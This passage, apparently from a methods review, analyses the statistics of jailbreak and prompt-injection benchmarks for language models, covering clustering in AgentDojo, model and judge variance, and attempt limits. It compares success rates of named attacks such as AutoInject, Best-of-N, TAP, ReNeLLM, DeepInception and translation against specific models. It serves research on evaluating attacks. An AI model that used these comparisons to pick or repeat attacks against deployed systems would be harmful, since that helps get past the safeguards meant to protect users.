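The *intra-cluster correlation*, $\rho$, is the correlation between the outcomes of two cases from the same group, or cluster. If $\rho=0$, knowing one outcome doesn't help predict the other, but if $\rho=1$, all cases in a cluster have the same outcome, so testing more than one of them adds no evidence.

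The average of $n$ independent outcomes has variance $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single outcome. If the cases come in clusters of $m$, each outcome also varies together with $m-1$ others, and each of those adds $\rho\sigma^2$ to the total. The variance of the average becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is the *design effect*, and dividing by it gives the effective sample size:

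$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Even a weak correlation matters when clusters are large. In Kaur's examples, a correlation of 0.1 gives a design effect of 1.9 with ten prompts per cluster and 3.4 with 25. At 25 prompts per cluster, the benchmark is only as precise as one with 29% as many independent prompts. The required sample grows by the same factor. Telling a 40% success rate from a 50% one requires 385 scenarios per method if they are independent, and about 1,300 if the design effect is 3.4.

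The formula also limits the effective sample size to $k/\rho$ for $k$ clusters, however many cases each cluster contains. Ten templates with a correlation of 0.1 provide no more evidence than 100 independent prompts, even with a million variants.

The formula is exact only if all clusters have the same size and correlation and the cases cluster in only one way. It also describes only the variance of the results, and the rest of their distribution matters when successes are rare. Kaur therefore calls putting $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ into a formula for independent trials a heuristic, and recommends a *beta-binomial* model, in which each cluster has its own success rate.

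Using the effective sample size correctly shows that clustering makes a result with no successes more likely, but it can greatly overstate the increase. Suppose an attack succeeds 1% of the time, and testers try it on 250 prompts in ten clusters of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within clusters. If the prompts were independent, the chance of seeing no successes would be 8%. Replacing 250 with the effective size of 74 gives 48%, while the beta-binomial model gives 29%.

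### AgentDojo's 949 pairs

Crossing two lists quickly produces a large number of test cases, as in AgentDojo, the benchmark of tool-using agents. AgentDojo has four suites, each a simulated workplace or service, and in each suite it pairs every user task with every *injection task*, the thing the attacker wants the agent to do. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of pairs in version 1.2.1, and the task numbering in the study by Chen and colleagues is consistent with the following composition.

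| Suite | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 14 | 560 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Total | 97 | 35 | 949 |

The 949 pairs thus come from 132 tasks, and Workspace alone supplies 59% of them. The first release had 629 pairs. Adding eight injection tasks to a suite with 40 user tasks would produce exactly the 320 extra pairs. *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a modified copy of the benchmark listed in the US government's data catalogue, added Workspace injection tasks about mass data theft, which the original benchmark later adopted. These tasks probably account for much of the increase. The number of pairs grew by half, but the benchmark gained only a few attacker goals with a common theme.

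The 949 pairs use 35 injection tasks, so each injection task appears in about 27 pairs on average. If outcomes that share an injection task have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is $1+26.1\times0.3\approx8.8$, and the 949 pairs carry as much information as about 107 independent ones. Adding user tasks would hardly help, because at this correlation 35 injection tasks are equivalent to at most 117 independent cases. The number of pairs per injection task also varies, from 40 in Workspace to 16 in Banking, which lowers the estimate from 107 to about 94.

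This calculation covers only half of the clustering. Two pairs can share an injection task or a user task, so a crossed design clusters in two directions. If $m_I$ and $m_U$ are the numbers of pairs per injection task and per user task, and $\rho_I$ and $\rho_U$ the two correlations, the design effect is approximately

$$1+(m_I-1)\rho_I+(m_U-1)\rho_U.$$

The two terms can be added because no two pairs share both tasks. Each user task appears in about ten pairs, so if the correlation between pairs that share a user task is also 0.3, the effective sample size falls to about 83.

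Researchers who cannot run all 949 pairs often use a subset, and the same calculation applies to it. *SecPO* (2026) ran its adaptive attacks on 80 pairs. Of these, 48 are Workspace pairs that combine eight user tasks with six injection tasks, and 12 are Travel pairs that combine three user tasks with four injection tasks. For some comparisons, Chen and colleagues used a different set of 80, with five user tasks and four injection tasks from each suite. With both correlations at 0.3, their 80 pairs provide about as much evidence as 26 independent pairs.

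### Clustered standard errors

The value of 0.3 is an assumption, which a designer needs before any results exist. Afterwards, the results themselves reveal how strongly the cases cluster. Miller recommends the *clustered standard error*, a method from the social sciences:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\mathrm{clustered}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}(s_{ic}-\bar s)(s_{jc}-\bar s)}.$$

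Here SE is the ordinary standard error, $s_{ic}$ is the score of case $i$ in cluster $c$, and $\bar s$ is the overall average. The sum runs over every pair of cases in the same cluster. If both scores are above the average or both are below it, the product of their deviations is positive and increases the clustered standard error. If cases in a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

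Miller applied the formula to Anthropic models' results on three tests of ability. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has the same mathematics problems in several languages. The last column gives a rough estimate of the correlation, calculated from the other columns with the design-effect formula.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Implied correlation |
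|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

With a standard error three times as large, DROP's 9,622 questions provide about as much evidence as 1,030 independent ones. MGSM most closely resembles a jailbreak benchmark that rewords each request ten times, and its correlation is close to the 0.3 assumed for AgentDojo. None of these tests involves an attacker, so they show only that such values occur.

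Miller's formula handles one kind of cluster. For a crossed benchmark, an analyst can extend the sum to every two test cases that share a user task or an injection task. The estimate is unreliable when there are few clusters, as in AgentDojo's Slack suite with its five injection tasks, because it depends on only a few cluster averages.

### Why comparisons need the correlation of the differences

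When two methods run on the same cases, the design effect should use the correlation of the differences between their outcomes. That correlation can be much lower than the correlation of the outcomes themselves, because pairing removes the effect of an attacker goal being easy or hard for both methods.

It can also be high. Suppose method A leads method B by 20 percentage points over AgentDojo's 949 pairs. The lead could be about the same on every injection task. Alternatively, A could always succeed and B always fail on seven of the 35 injection tasks, with identical performance on the other 28. In the second case, a calculation over individual pairs gives a standard error of 1.3 points. But the whole lead comes from seven attacker goals, so the standard error for predicting performance on new goals is about 6.8 points. The two cases cannot be distinguished from the overall success rates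 alone.

Miller gives a clustered version of the paired comparison, which applies the same sum to the differences. In a crossed benchmark, the differences can again cluster by both user task and injection task.

### Two analyses from 2026

Chen and colleagues used the individual pair as their unit of analysis. Their method, AutoInject, succeeded on 58.0% of AgentDojo's 949 pairs against Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the best hand-written attack template succeeded on 23.6%. They report a 95% Wilson interval of 54.8% to 61.1% for AutoInject and a p-value below 0.0001 from McNemar's test, the paired test described earlier.

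They justify this by describing the outcomes as Poisson-binomial, meaning that each pair has its own success probability and the outcomes are independent. This fairly describes repeating the experiment on the same 949 pairs, because AutoInject trains a separate attack for each pair. The interval therefore supports a claim about these pairs. A claim about new attacker goals needs a wider interval, because it treats the 35 injection tasks as a sample. With the assumed effective size of 107, the interval would run from about 49% to 67%, but a lead of 34 points is still much larger than this uncertainty.

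AutoInject's narrower results might not stay significant if outcomes within an injection task are correlated. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AutoInject succeeded on 12.6% of the 144 Banking pairs and the best template on 5.7%, a lead of about 2.2 standard errors (p = 0.031). The Banking suite has nine injection tasks with 16 pairs each, and a correlation of only 0.014 among the differences between the two methods within a task would push the p-value above 5%.

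On a model trained to resist injections, AutoInject succeeded on seven of 32 pairs and the best template succeeded on one. Chen and colleagues report that this difference is also significant. McNemar's test assumes that the pairs on which the two methods' results differ are independent of each other, which would be wrong if most of AutoInject's six additional successes involved the same one or two attacker goals.

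Another experiment tested whether attacks trained on one model worked on others, using a single injection task paired with each of the 16 Banking user tasks. On GPT-4o-mini, AutoInject averaged 45.0% and an earlier method averaged 22.9%. The test compared 15 training runs of AutoInject with three of the earlier method, so the unit of analysis was the training run. The result is evidence that newly trained AutoInject attacks would lead again on these 16 pairs, but one injection task can't show how the lead varies across attacker goals.

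Zhang and colleagues used a *case bootstrap*, which resamples whole cases. They drew 90 cases at random from their 90, with replacement, so some appeared several times and others not at all. They kept every attack with its case and recalculated the success rates. They repeated the whole process 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results.

Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 17.0% of the 7,165 runs, with an interval of 13.3% to 21.1%. Treating the runs as independent would have given an interval of about 16.2% to 17.9%, less than a quarter as wide. By the design-effect formula, this difference in width implies a correlation of about 0.24 between runs from the same case. The estimate comes from a real attack benchmark, but it also includes the similarity between models facing the same attack.

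Treating cases rather than runs as the independent unit changes one of their conclusions about attack mechanisms. Texts that misstated the current facts succeeded in 18.6% of runs, and texts that stated the attacker's aim succeeded in 15.0%. If the runs were independent, this gap of 3.6 percentage points would be significant, with an interval from 0.7 to 6.5. The case bootstrap gives an interval from −3.4 to 10.9, so the data don't settle which mechanism works better. Texts that invented a false rule succeeded in 21.2% of runs, and their lead of 6.2 points over stated aims remains significant under the case bootstrap, with an interval from 2.0 to 10.4.

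Two defences that Zhang and colleagues tested show how much the correlation of the differences matters. Spotlighting, which marks the text that tools return, lowered the success rate by 1.4 points, and Progent, which checks the agent's actions against a set of rules, lowered it by 1.6. The interval for Spotlighting's effect runs from −2.3 to −0.6, far narrower than the interval for the success rate with or without it, because Spotlighting changed the results only slightly and fairly evenly. Progent's interval is wider, from −4.0 to +0.6, because its effect was very uneven. Success fell from 14.8% to 6.4% in the office environment but rose slightly in the other two.

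The case bootstrap supports claims about new cases built in the same way for these three environments. It does not support claims about other models, since every draw used the same five. It also treats the 90 cases as independent, although cases in one environment share their tools and policies. Even so, it addresses whether the result would hold for attacks that nobody has written yet, which is what most readers of a benchmark want to know. The pair-level intervals of Chen and colleagues address this only if the pairs are nearly independent.

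### What repeated runs can and cannot add

As in the paired comparisons of the previous section, running every case several times reduces the random variation between runs but not the variation between cases. For a single average, Miller separates the two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]/K}{n}.$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the estimated average, $x$ is a case's true success probability, $\sigma_i^2$ is the random variation between runs of case $i$, and $K$ is the number of runs per case.

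In Miller's example, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The variance between cases is then 1/12, and the average variance within a case is 1/6 for a single run. Two runs per case cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half and six by five ninths. More runs reduce only the variance within cases, so they can't cut the total by more than two thirds.

Repeated runs of the same scenario also form a cluster, and in this example the correlation between them is 1/3. Running each of the invented benchmark's 24 scenarios ten times against one model gives 240 runs for one attack method. These provide as much evidence as 60 independent scenarios, and even unlimited runs of the same 24 scenarios would provide no more than 72 independent ones. An error bar calculated as if all 240 runs were separate cases would be half as wide as it should be.

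Lowering the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its replies are, doesn't solve the problem either. At temperature zero a model gives nearly the same reply each time, but Miller shows that this can just move the variation from repeated runs to differences between cases. In an example with true-or-false answers, the model always gets a case right if it previously did so 60% of the time, and always gets it wrong if it was previously right 40% of the time. The variance between cases triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated runs can no longer reduce the total. Deployed models often run at a higher temperature, so testing at zero also changes what the test measures.

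Run-to-run variation can be large enough to look like a difference between methods. *AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested one jailbreak method on every pairing of six models and seven harmful goals, 42 attacks in all, and repeated the full set three times with identical settings. By the paper's stricter standard of success, the method scored 66.7%, 69.0% and 78.6%. The first and last scores differ by about 12 points, which many readers would take as a real lead if the scores came from two different methods.

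The spread among the three full runs is about what chance would produce. If 42 independent attacks each succeed 71% of the time, the overall success rate typically varies by about seven percentage points from run to run. Shen and colleagues also tested a shortened version of their method, which scored 71.4% in its only run. They compared it with the best of the three full runs and acknowledged that this exaggerates the loss. The three full runs also average 71.4%, so comparing the shortened version with that average provides no evidence that shortening the method reduced its success.

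The three runs contain 126 attacks, which give a better estimate of how the method performs on this grid, but they cover only seven goals, one for each type of harm. The team warns against reading much into results for a single model, which come from seven attacks per run, or for a single type of harm, which come from six.

### Stating the unit of analysis

A reader can correct for clustering only if the report states what it counted. An early example is the model card Anthropic published for Claude 2 in 2023. According to Kaur, the card reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 held-out prompts. Counted by prompt, the rate is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

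But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so the evaluation covered 1,640 responses. The rate per response matters because users receive responses, but the card doesn't give enough information to calculate it. If a prompt counted as harmful when at least one of its five responses was, the number of harmful responses could be anywhere from four to 20, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. According to the card, about half of the responses to one of the four prompts were problematic. Kaur reads this as a verbal description of intra-cluster correlation.

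Kaur also did a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models. Only one result in them came with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact total, and none came with the information needed to adjust for clustering. Kaur proposes reporting whether the unit is a prompt, a response or a whole attack campaign, how many responses each prompt received, and either the correlation or the effective sample size. For a crossed benchmark such as AgentDojo, a file with the outcome of every pair, labelled by user task and injection task, would let readers calculate the rest themselves.

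## How many target models are needed, and what judges and attempt limits add

The number of target models an attack benchmark needs depends on the claim it is meant to support. Three models are enough to show that method A beats method B on those three, but rarely enough to show that A beats B on AI models in general, because A's lead varies from one model to the next and adding scenarios does not average that variation out. With three models, A's average lead is significant in a t-test only if it exceeds 2.48 times the standard deviation of the lead across models. With ten models, the threshold drops to 0.72 times.

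The judge and the limit on attempts can also change which method looks better. In one study of 50 requests, the same attack method ranked first of eight under one judge and last under another.

### Fixed and random effects

Target models are a *fixed* effect if the claim covers only the models tested, so a repeat of the experiment would use the same models. They are a *random* effect if the tested models stand in for a larger population. A repeat would then use different models, so the analysis has to account for how results vary from model to model.

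Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, explain the difference with the example of a pet-food company that compares two recipes. Each day for 28 days, the company gives a cat one recipe in the morning and the other in the evening, for a total of 56 meals, but only seven cats take part. Each cat has its own appetite and may prefer one recipe for its own reasons, so 56 meals eaten by seven cats are weaker evidence about cats in general than 56 meals eaten by 56 cats.

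Psychologists ran into this problem in language experiments, where many people respond to the same list of words or sentences. The usual analysis treated the people as a sample but the words as fixed, which Herbert Clark named the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973. Clark argued that words have idiosyncrasies just as people do, so a result might hold only for the words on the list. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated tests that account for variation among only the people or only the words. In extreme cases, the false-positive rate was at least ten times the intended rate.

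Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical Power and Optimal Design in Experiments*, worked out how this affects power. When every participant responds to every stimulus, adding participants does not usually bring power close to 100%. Power levels off at a maximum that depends on the sample of stimuli and can be low. In a later paper, *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, the same researchers argue that a replication should use new stimuli as well as new participants. Attack benchmarks usually have many scenarios and few models, so the models are the equivalent of the short word list. Repeating a comparison with new scenarios on the same three models does not test whether the result depended on those three.

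Both kinds of claim are legitimate, since a company that runs one model in one product may not care about any other. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) uses simulated data in which three language models grade English learners' writing to show how much the choice can matter. The reliability of the average grade is 0.93 if the three models represent capable models in general, and 0.98 if the claim is only about those three. Kishore accepts the higher figure for the narrower claim, and asks researchers to state which claim they are making.

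### Why more scenarios cannot replace more models

Suppose testers run methods A and B once on every combination of $M$ target models and $S$ scenarios. For each combination they subtract B's outcome from A's, and they average the differences to get A's overall lead, $\bar D$. If models and scenarios are both random samples, the variance of that average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar D)=\frac{\sigma_M^2}{M}+\frac{\sigma_S^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{MS}.$$

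Here $\sigma_M^2$ measures how much A's true lead varies from model to model (the interaction between method and model), and $\sigma_S^2$ measures how much it varies from scenario to scenario. The remainder, $\sigma_R^2$, covers effects specific to one model in one scenario and random variation between runs. A model that is equally easy for both methods adds nothing to $\sigma_M^2$, because its weakness cancels in the subtraction.

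As $S$ grows, the second and third terms shrink towards zero, but $\sigma_M^2/M$ stays the same. The invented benchmark from the first section has 24 scenarios and three models. Let the standard deviations be 20 percentage points for models, 20 for scenarios and 45 for the remainder, which fits two methods that disagree on roughly 30% of the combinations. In squared points, the variance is then

$$\frac{400}{3}+\frac{400}{24}+\frac{2025}{72}\approx 133+17+28=178,$$

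so the standard error is 13.3 points, and the models account for three quarters of the variance. Ten times as many scenarios would reduce the standard error to 11.7 points, and an endless supply would reduce it to 11.5. Doubling the number of models to six, with the original 24 scenarios, would reduce it to 9.9.

### How large a lead has to be

The simplest way to test a general claim is to calculate A's lead on each model and apply a t-test to see whether the average lead differs from zero. The result is significant at the two-sided 5% level if the average lead exceeds $t_{M-1}/\sqrt{M}$ times the standard deviation of the leads across models, where $t_{M-1}$ is the test's cut-off for $M$ models.

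| Target models | Average lead needed, in standard deviations | The same in points, if the standard deviation is 20 | True lead detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 | 49.7 points | 65 points |
| 5 | 1.24 | 24.8 points | 34 points |
| 10 | 0.72 | 14.3 points | 20 points |
| 20 | 0.47 | 9.4 points | 13 points |

The requirement for three models is so high because the t-test's cut-off is 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96. The cut-off is larger because three numbers give a very poor estimate of a standard deviation. If the leads on three models have a standard deviation of 20 points, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 10 to more than 120.

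In the invented benchmark, suppose A beats B by a net 11 of the 24 scenarios on one model, six on another and one on the third. These leads of 46, 25 and 4 points average 25, with a standard deviation of 21. With this much spread across three models, the average would have to reach about 52 points to be statistically significant. The p-value is 0.17, and the 95% confidence interval for A's average lead on models in general runs from −27 to 77 points.

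Pooling the 72 comparisons would give a very different result. If the methods disagree in 22 of them and A wins 20, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.0001. But this test wrongly treats three attacks on the same scenario as independent. A better analysis of the fixed claim averages the three differences within each scenario and uses the 24 averages. In this example, A's lead would still be more than 2.5 standard errors above zero. The data therefore support the claim that A is better on these three models but leave the general claim open.

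The t-test assumes that A's leads follow a bell curve across models, and three models are too few to check this. Counting the models on which A leads avoids the assumption, but reaching significance then requires at least six models, with A ahead on all of them. The arithmetic is the same as for the exact test of paired scenarios, which needed at least six disagreements.

### How much leads vary in practice

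The assumed standard deviation of 20 points may be too low. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 attack methods with the same limit on calls to the target model. The table shows three of the methods on 200 harmful requests, with up to 100 calls per request. Best-of-N randomly changes the text of a request until one version succeeds. TAP uses an attacker model to write and prune a tree of prompts. ReNeLLM uses a model to reword the request, then places it inside another task.

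| Target model | Best-of-N | TAP | ReNeLLM | Best-of-N minus TAP | ReNeLLM minus TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.0% | 91.5% | 99.0% | +4.5 | +7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 94.5% | 99.5% | −1.5 | +5.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 92.0% | 58.0% | 99.5% | +34.0 | +41.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.0% | 22.5% | 97.0% | +48.5 | +74.5 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 85.0% | 98.5% | −30.5 | +13.5 |
| Average | 81.3% | 70.3% | 98.7% | +11.0 | +28.4 |

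Best-of-N leads TAP by 11 points on average, but the lead varies widely across the five models. Its standard deviation is 31 points, while chance alone would produce a standard deviation of at most about 5 points with 200 requests per model. Treating the 1,000 combinations of request and model as independent would ignore this variation and put the average lead nearly six standard errors from zero. When the five models are treated as the sample, the 95% interval for the average lead runs from −28 to 50 points, so these results do not show which method would do better on a sixth model.

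ReNeLLM beats TAP on all five models, by 28 points on average. Even this lead is not significant in a t-test on the five differences (p = 0.10) or in a two-sided sign test on the 5–0 count (p = 0.0625). It did not hold on every model in a later experiment by He and colleagues, which compared the two methods on the two gpt-oss models and three new ones, with 100 requests, a limit of 20 calls and a different judge. ReNeLLM again did better on both gpt-oss models, and also on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but TAP did better on GPT-5, by 50% to 31%, and on Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 43% to 21%. The changed conditions make the two experiments hard to compare, but all five models in the later one faced the same conditions, and the better method still varied by model.

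Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks from the papers that describe them, then ran each attack on ten target models with the same requests and the same judge. On GPT-OSS-120B, the attacks succeeded only 9% of the time on average and 15 of them never succeeded, but one succeeded 82% of the time. On GPT-5.1, success rates ranged from 0% to 94%. One attack that never succeeded on GPT-OSS-120B always succeeded on Qwen3-14B.

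The ranking of whole families of methods also reversed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.1. Attacks that revise their prompts in response to the target's replies averaged 71.5% on GPT-4 and 26.8% on GPT-5.1, while attacks that sample many candidate prompts and keep the best averaged 45.0% and 50.9%. This reversal is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on one method. By the paper's own labels, only five of the 30 attacks use sampling, and two of those are variants of a single method that scored 94% and 90% on GPT-5.1. The other three averaged about 24%, slightly less than the attacks that revise.

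Some of the variation in leads comes from measuring them in percentage points. If method A always triples the odds of success, it raises a 50% success rate on a weak model to 75%, a lead of 25 points, but raises a 2% rate on a strong model only to about 6%, a lead of about 4 points. The choice of scale can't explain leads that change sign, however, as several of these did.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, measured variation on the log-odds scale, which avoids this distortion. They wrote 45 versions of the instructions that tell an attacker what harm to look for, and an attacker model used them to produce 22,500 attacks on five target models. The variance in log-odds was 0.074 between target models, 0.046 between domains of harm and 0.021 between the templates behind the instructions. At that level of variation between targets,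 one that is a standard deviation weaker than average has about 1.3 times the odds of failing, which would raise the attack success rate from the study's overall figure of about 17% to 21%.

These numbers do not estimate $\sigma_M^2$, because the analysis gives each target model only a *random intercept*. This allows some models to be easier to attack than others but assumes that a change of instructions has the same effect on all of them. Estimating the interaction requires a *random slope*, which lets the effect differ between models. Barr and colleagues found in simulations that leaving out random slopes when effects vary can produce extremely high false-positive rates.

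The effects in this study varied between targets. When the instructions named a harm to personal autonomy more specifically, the success rate fell from 26.6% to 21.4% on Mistral-Small and from 23.8% to 9.7% on an older Mistral model. The tests that assume a common effect may therefore overstate the certainty of some of the study's conclusions for other targets. However, Feffer and colleagues found the same main patterns when they added a proprietary frontier model as a sixth target.

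### Models are not a random sample

An obvious objection is that testers don't choose target models at random. They use the models they can afford, run and legally attack. Feffer and colleagues chose models whose licences permit adversarial testing, three from Mistral and two from the GLM family. Of the ten models Fang and colleagues tested, five come from OpenAI, two from Anthropic, two from Meta and one from Alibaba.

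Models from one developer may share training data and safety methods, so they may form clusters like those in the previous section. If leads on two models from the same developer had a correlation of 0.5, the ten models would provide about as much information as 4.5 independent ones, and the five-model row of the table would be a better guide than the ten-model row. The correlation is unknown, and sharing a developer may matter little, since the average success rate was 9% on GPT-OSS-120B and 79% on GPT-3.5-Turbo, both made by OpenAI.

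A more serious problem is that new models replace the ones tested. Readers usually want to know about the models they will use next year, and no sample of existing models is a random sample of those. Developers may train new models to resist a published attack, which could eliminate its lead over other attacks. The variation among current models does not reflect this risk, so testing more models from the same year would narrow the confidence interval without accounting for it.

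Researchers can treat the models as fixed and name them in every conclusion, which is reasonable, especially with only three. But if they test three models and then claim that their method is more effective against language models in general, they are treating the models as random effects, even if they leave the model term out of the error bar. Because the models weren't randomly sampled, an interval calculated from the method's lead on each model is probably too narrow, and an interval that leaves out variation between models is even narrower.

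### Judges as another small sample

Researchers can treat judges the same way as target models. *Generalizability theory*, a method from educational testing, estimates how much of the variation in a set of scores comes from each source, such as questions or raters. Researchers then use these estimates to predict how reliable an average would be with more questions or raters. Kishore's tutorial and Anand's much larger study of AI judges, *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), both use this method.

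Anand analysed 350,000 judgments of replies from AI systems. The systems were mostly 14 language models, each with three prompt configurations, and nine AI judges rated their replies from 0 to 5 with the same instructions. For $J$ judges, $I$ items and $T$ runs of each judgment, the error variance of a system's average score relative to the others is

$$V=\frac{\sigma_J^2}{J}+\frac{\sigma_I^2}{I}+\frac{1}{IJ}\left(\sigma_{IJ}^2+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{T}\right).$$

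This has the same form as the formula for models and scenarios. The term $\sigma_J^2$ measures how far judges disagree about which systems are better, as opposed to how strict they are overall, and the number of items does not appear under it. Reliability is the share of the variance in average scores that reflects real differences between systems. If those differences have variance $\tau^2$, it equals $\tau^2/(\tau^2+V)$. With one judge and an endless supply of items, it cannot exceed

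$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_J^2}.$$

Anand estimated this ceiling for items from three public benchmarks of chat quality and for a set of items chosen because systems' scores on them differed widely. The table also gives the number of judges needed, with 30 items and three runs of each judgment, to reach a reliability of 0.8, a conventional minimum.

| Items | Ceiling with one of nine judges | Judges needed | Ceiling with one of six current judges | Judges needed |
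|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 25 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 7 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Selected items | 0.746 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 2 | 0.918 | 1 |

The ceiling depends heavily on which judges count as acceptable. The panel of nine includes a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one, and a duplicate of another judge, accessed through a different provider. Anand considers the six current models the more realistic panel, and with them only MT-Bench stays below 0.8.

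Anand advises adding judges before items, but the 25 judges for MT-Bench are partly a result of having only 30 items, because the item term alone then uses up most of the permitted error. Anand's variance estimates imply that about six judges would be enough with 60 items. Having a single judge or few items limits precision, and adding more of the other does not remove that limit.

The way judges score matters even more. With MT-Bench's own instructions, 1–10 scale and reference answers, the ceiling on matched material rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3. Anand also had four judges choose the better of two replies instead of rating each separately. The ceiling for these pairwise choices was 0.986 (95% interval 0.934 to 1.000), so one judge was enough, although this estimate comes from only 11 systems. Pairwise choice also introduced an order bias. A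 system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first, which testers can balance by presenting every pair in both orders.

None of these were attack benchmarks. Their judges rated the general quality of replies, whereas most attack judges classify each reply as harmful or not. The same algebra applies to attack benchmarks, with attack methods in place of systems, but the ceilings in the table do not.

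High reliability also does not show that the judges are right. On a set of news summaries that experts had rated, Anand raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96 by using nine judges and 50 items instead of one judge and 10 items, but the rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. Judges who make the same mistake agree with one another, and averaging their scores does not remove the mistake.

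### When judges define success differently

Averaging judges makes sense only if they measure the same thing. Kishore argues that two wordings of the same grading criteria are interchangeable, but that adding a criterion changes what is measured. Judges in jailbreak research often use different criteria.

Nguyen and colleagues applied three judges to eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, with 50 requests per model. Keyword matching counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A classifier trained on human preferences gives each reply a risk score. The third judge, a larger Qwen3 model given StrongREJECT's instructions, uses the strictest definition of success. It checks whether the reply refuses and rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 1 to 5. Under the published scoring rule, a reply that does not refuse is a success if the two ratings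 add up to more than 6.

| Attack method | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |

Translation leads persuasion by 34 points under keyword matching and 56 under the classifier, but trails it by 50 under the StrongREJECT criteria. It ranks first of the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. This is probably because many of the replies contain no refusal but are of no use to an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's final replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

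No judge was consistently stricter than the others, since nested fiction had no successes under the classifier and 56 out of 150 under the StrongREJECT criteria. An average of the three percentages would not be meaningful. Testers first have to decide whether success means that the model did not refuse or that it produced useful harmful content, and then find out how accurately a judge detects it.

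The study did not measure the judges' accuracy. Nobody labelled the replies independently, so the results show only that the judges disagree. When an attack produced several replies, the judges also differed in how they chose the one that counted, so each percentage depends on that choice as well as on the judge's verdict. The Qwen3 model that acted as the strict judge had also written the prompts for the persuasion attack, which ranked first under that judge. These problems do not easily explain the main result for translation, because it appeared on every target model. Keyword matching scored translation at 92% or higher on each model, while the strict judge scored it at 6% or lower.

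### Attempt limits

Extra attempts raise the ASR even if the attack does not improve. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. An attack with a 1% chance per attempt succeeds in about 60% of scenarios with 90 attempts per scenario.

Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna by changing their attempt limits. Originally, DeepInception had one reply per request and succeeded on 32% of requests, while a rewriting attack that ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each succeeded on 64%. When the researchers allowed DeepInception five replies and cut rewriting to one search of up to five rounds, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%.

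The experiment cannot show how much of this change comes from the number of attempts, because rewriting lost four of its five starting points as well as most of its replies, and each round builds on the one before. The researchers also ran each version only once, on a single model.

DeepInception's own improvement is easier to interpret, and it was smaller than the formula predicts. If each of five independent attempts had a 32% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 85% of the time, compared with the observed 66%. One likely reason is that requests differ in difficulty, so many of the extra attempts go to requests on which the attack hardly ever works. Using the formula to adjust a published ASR for a different number of attempts can therefore give a badly wrong estimate.

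With enough attempts, requests can succeed even without an attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the 50 original requests 100 times each. With one attempt, none succeeded under any judge. With 100, the success rate was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the strict judge. One of the researchers estimated it at about 42% from an informal reading. A comparison that gives an attack 100 attempts should also give the original requests 100 attempts.

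More attempts also make a judge's mistakes more likely to affect the result, because a single wrongly accepted reply can turn a failed scenario into a success. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it will report a success in 63% of scenarios after 100 attempts, even if the attack never works. Testers who check a judge against human labels one reply at a time could easily miss this.

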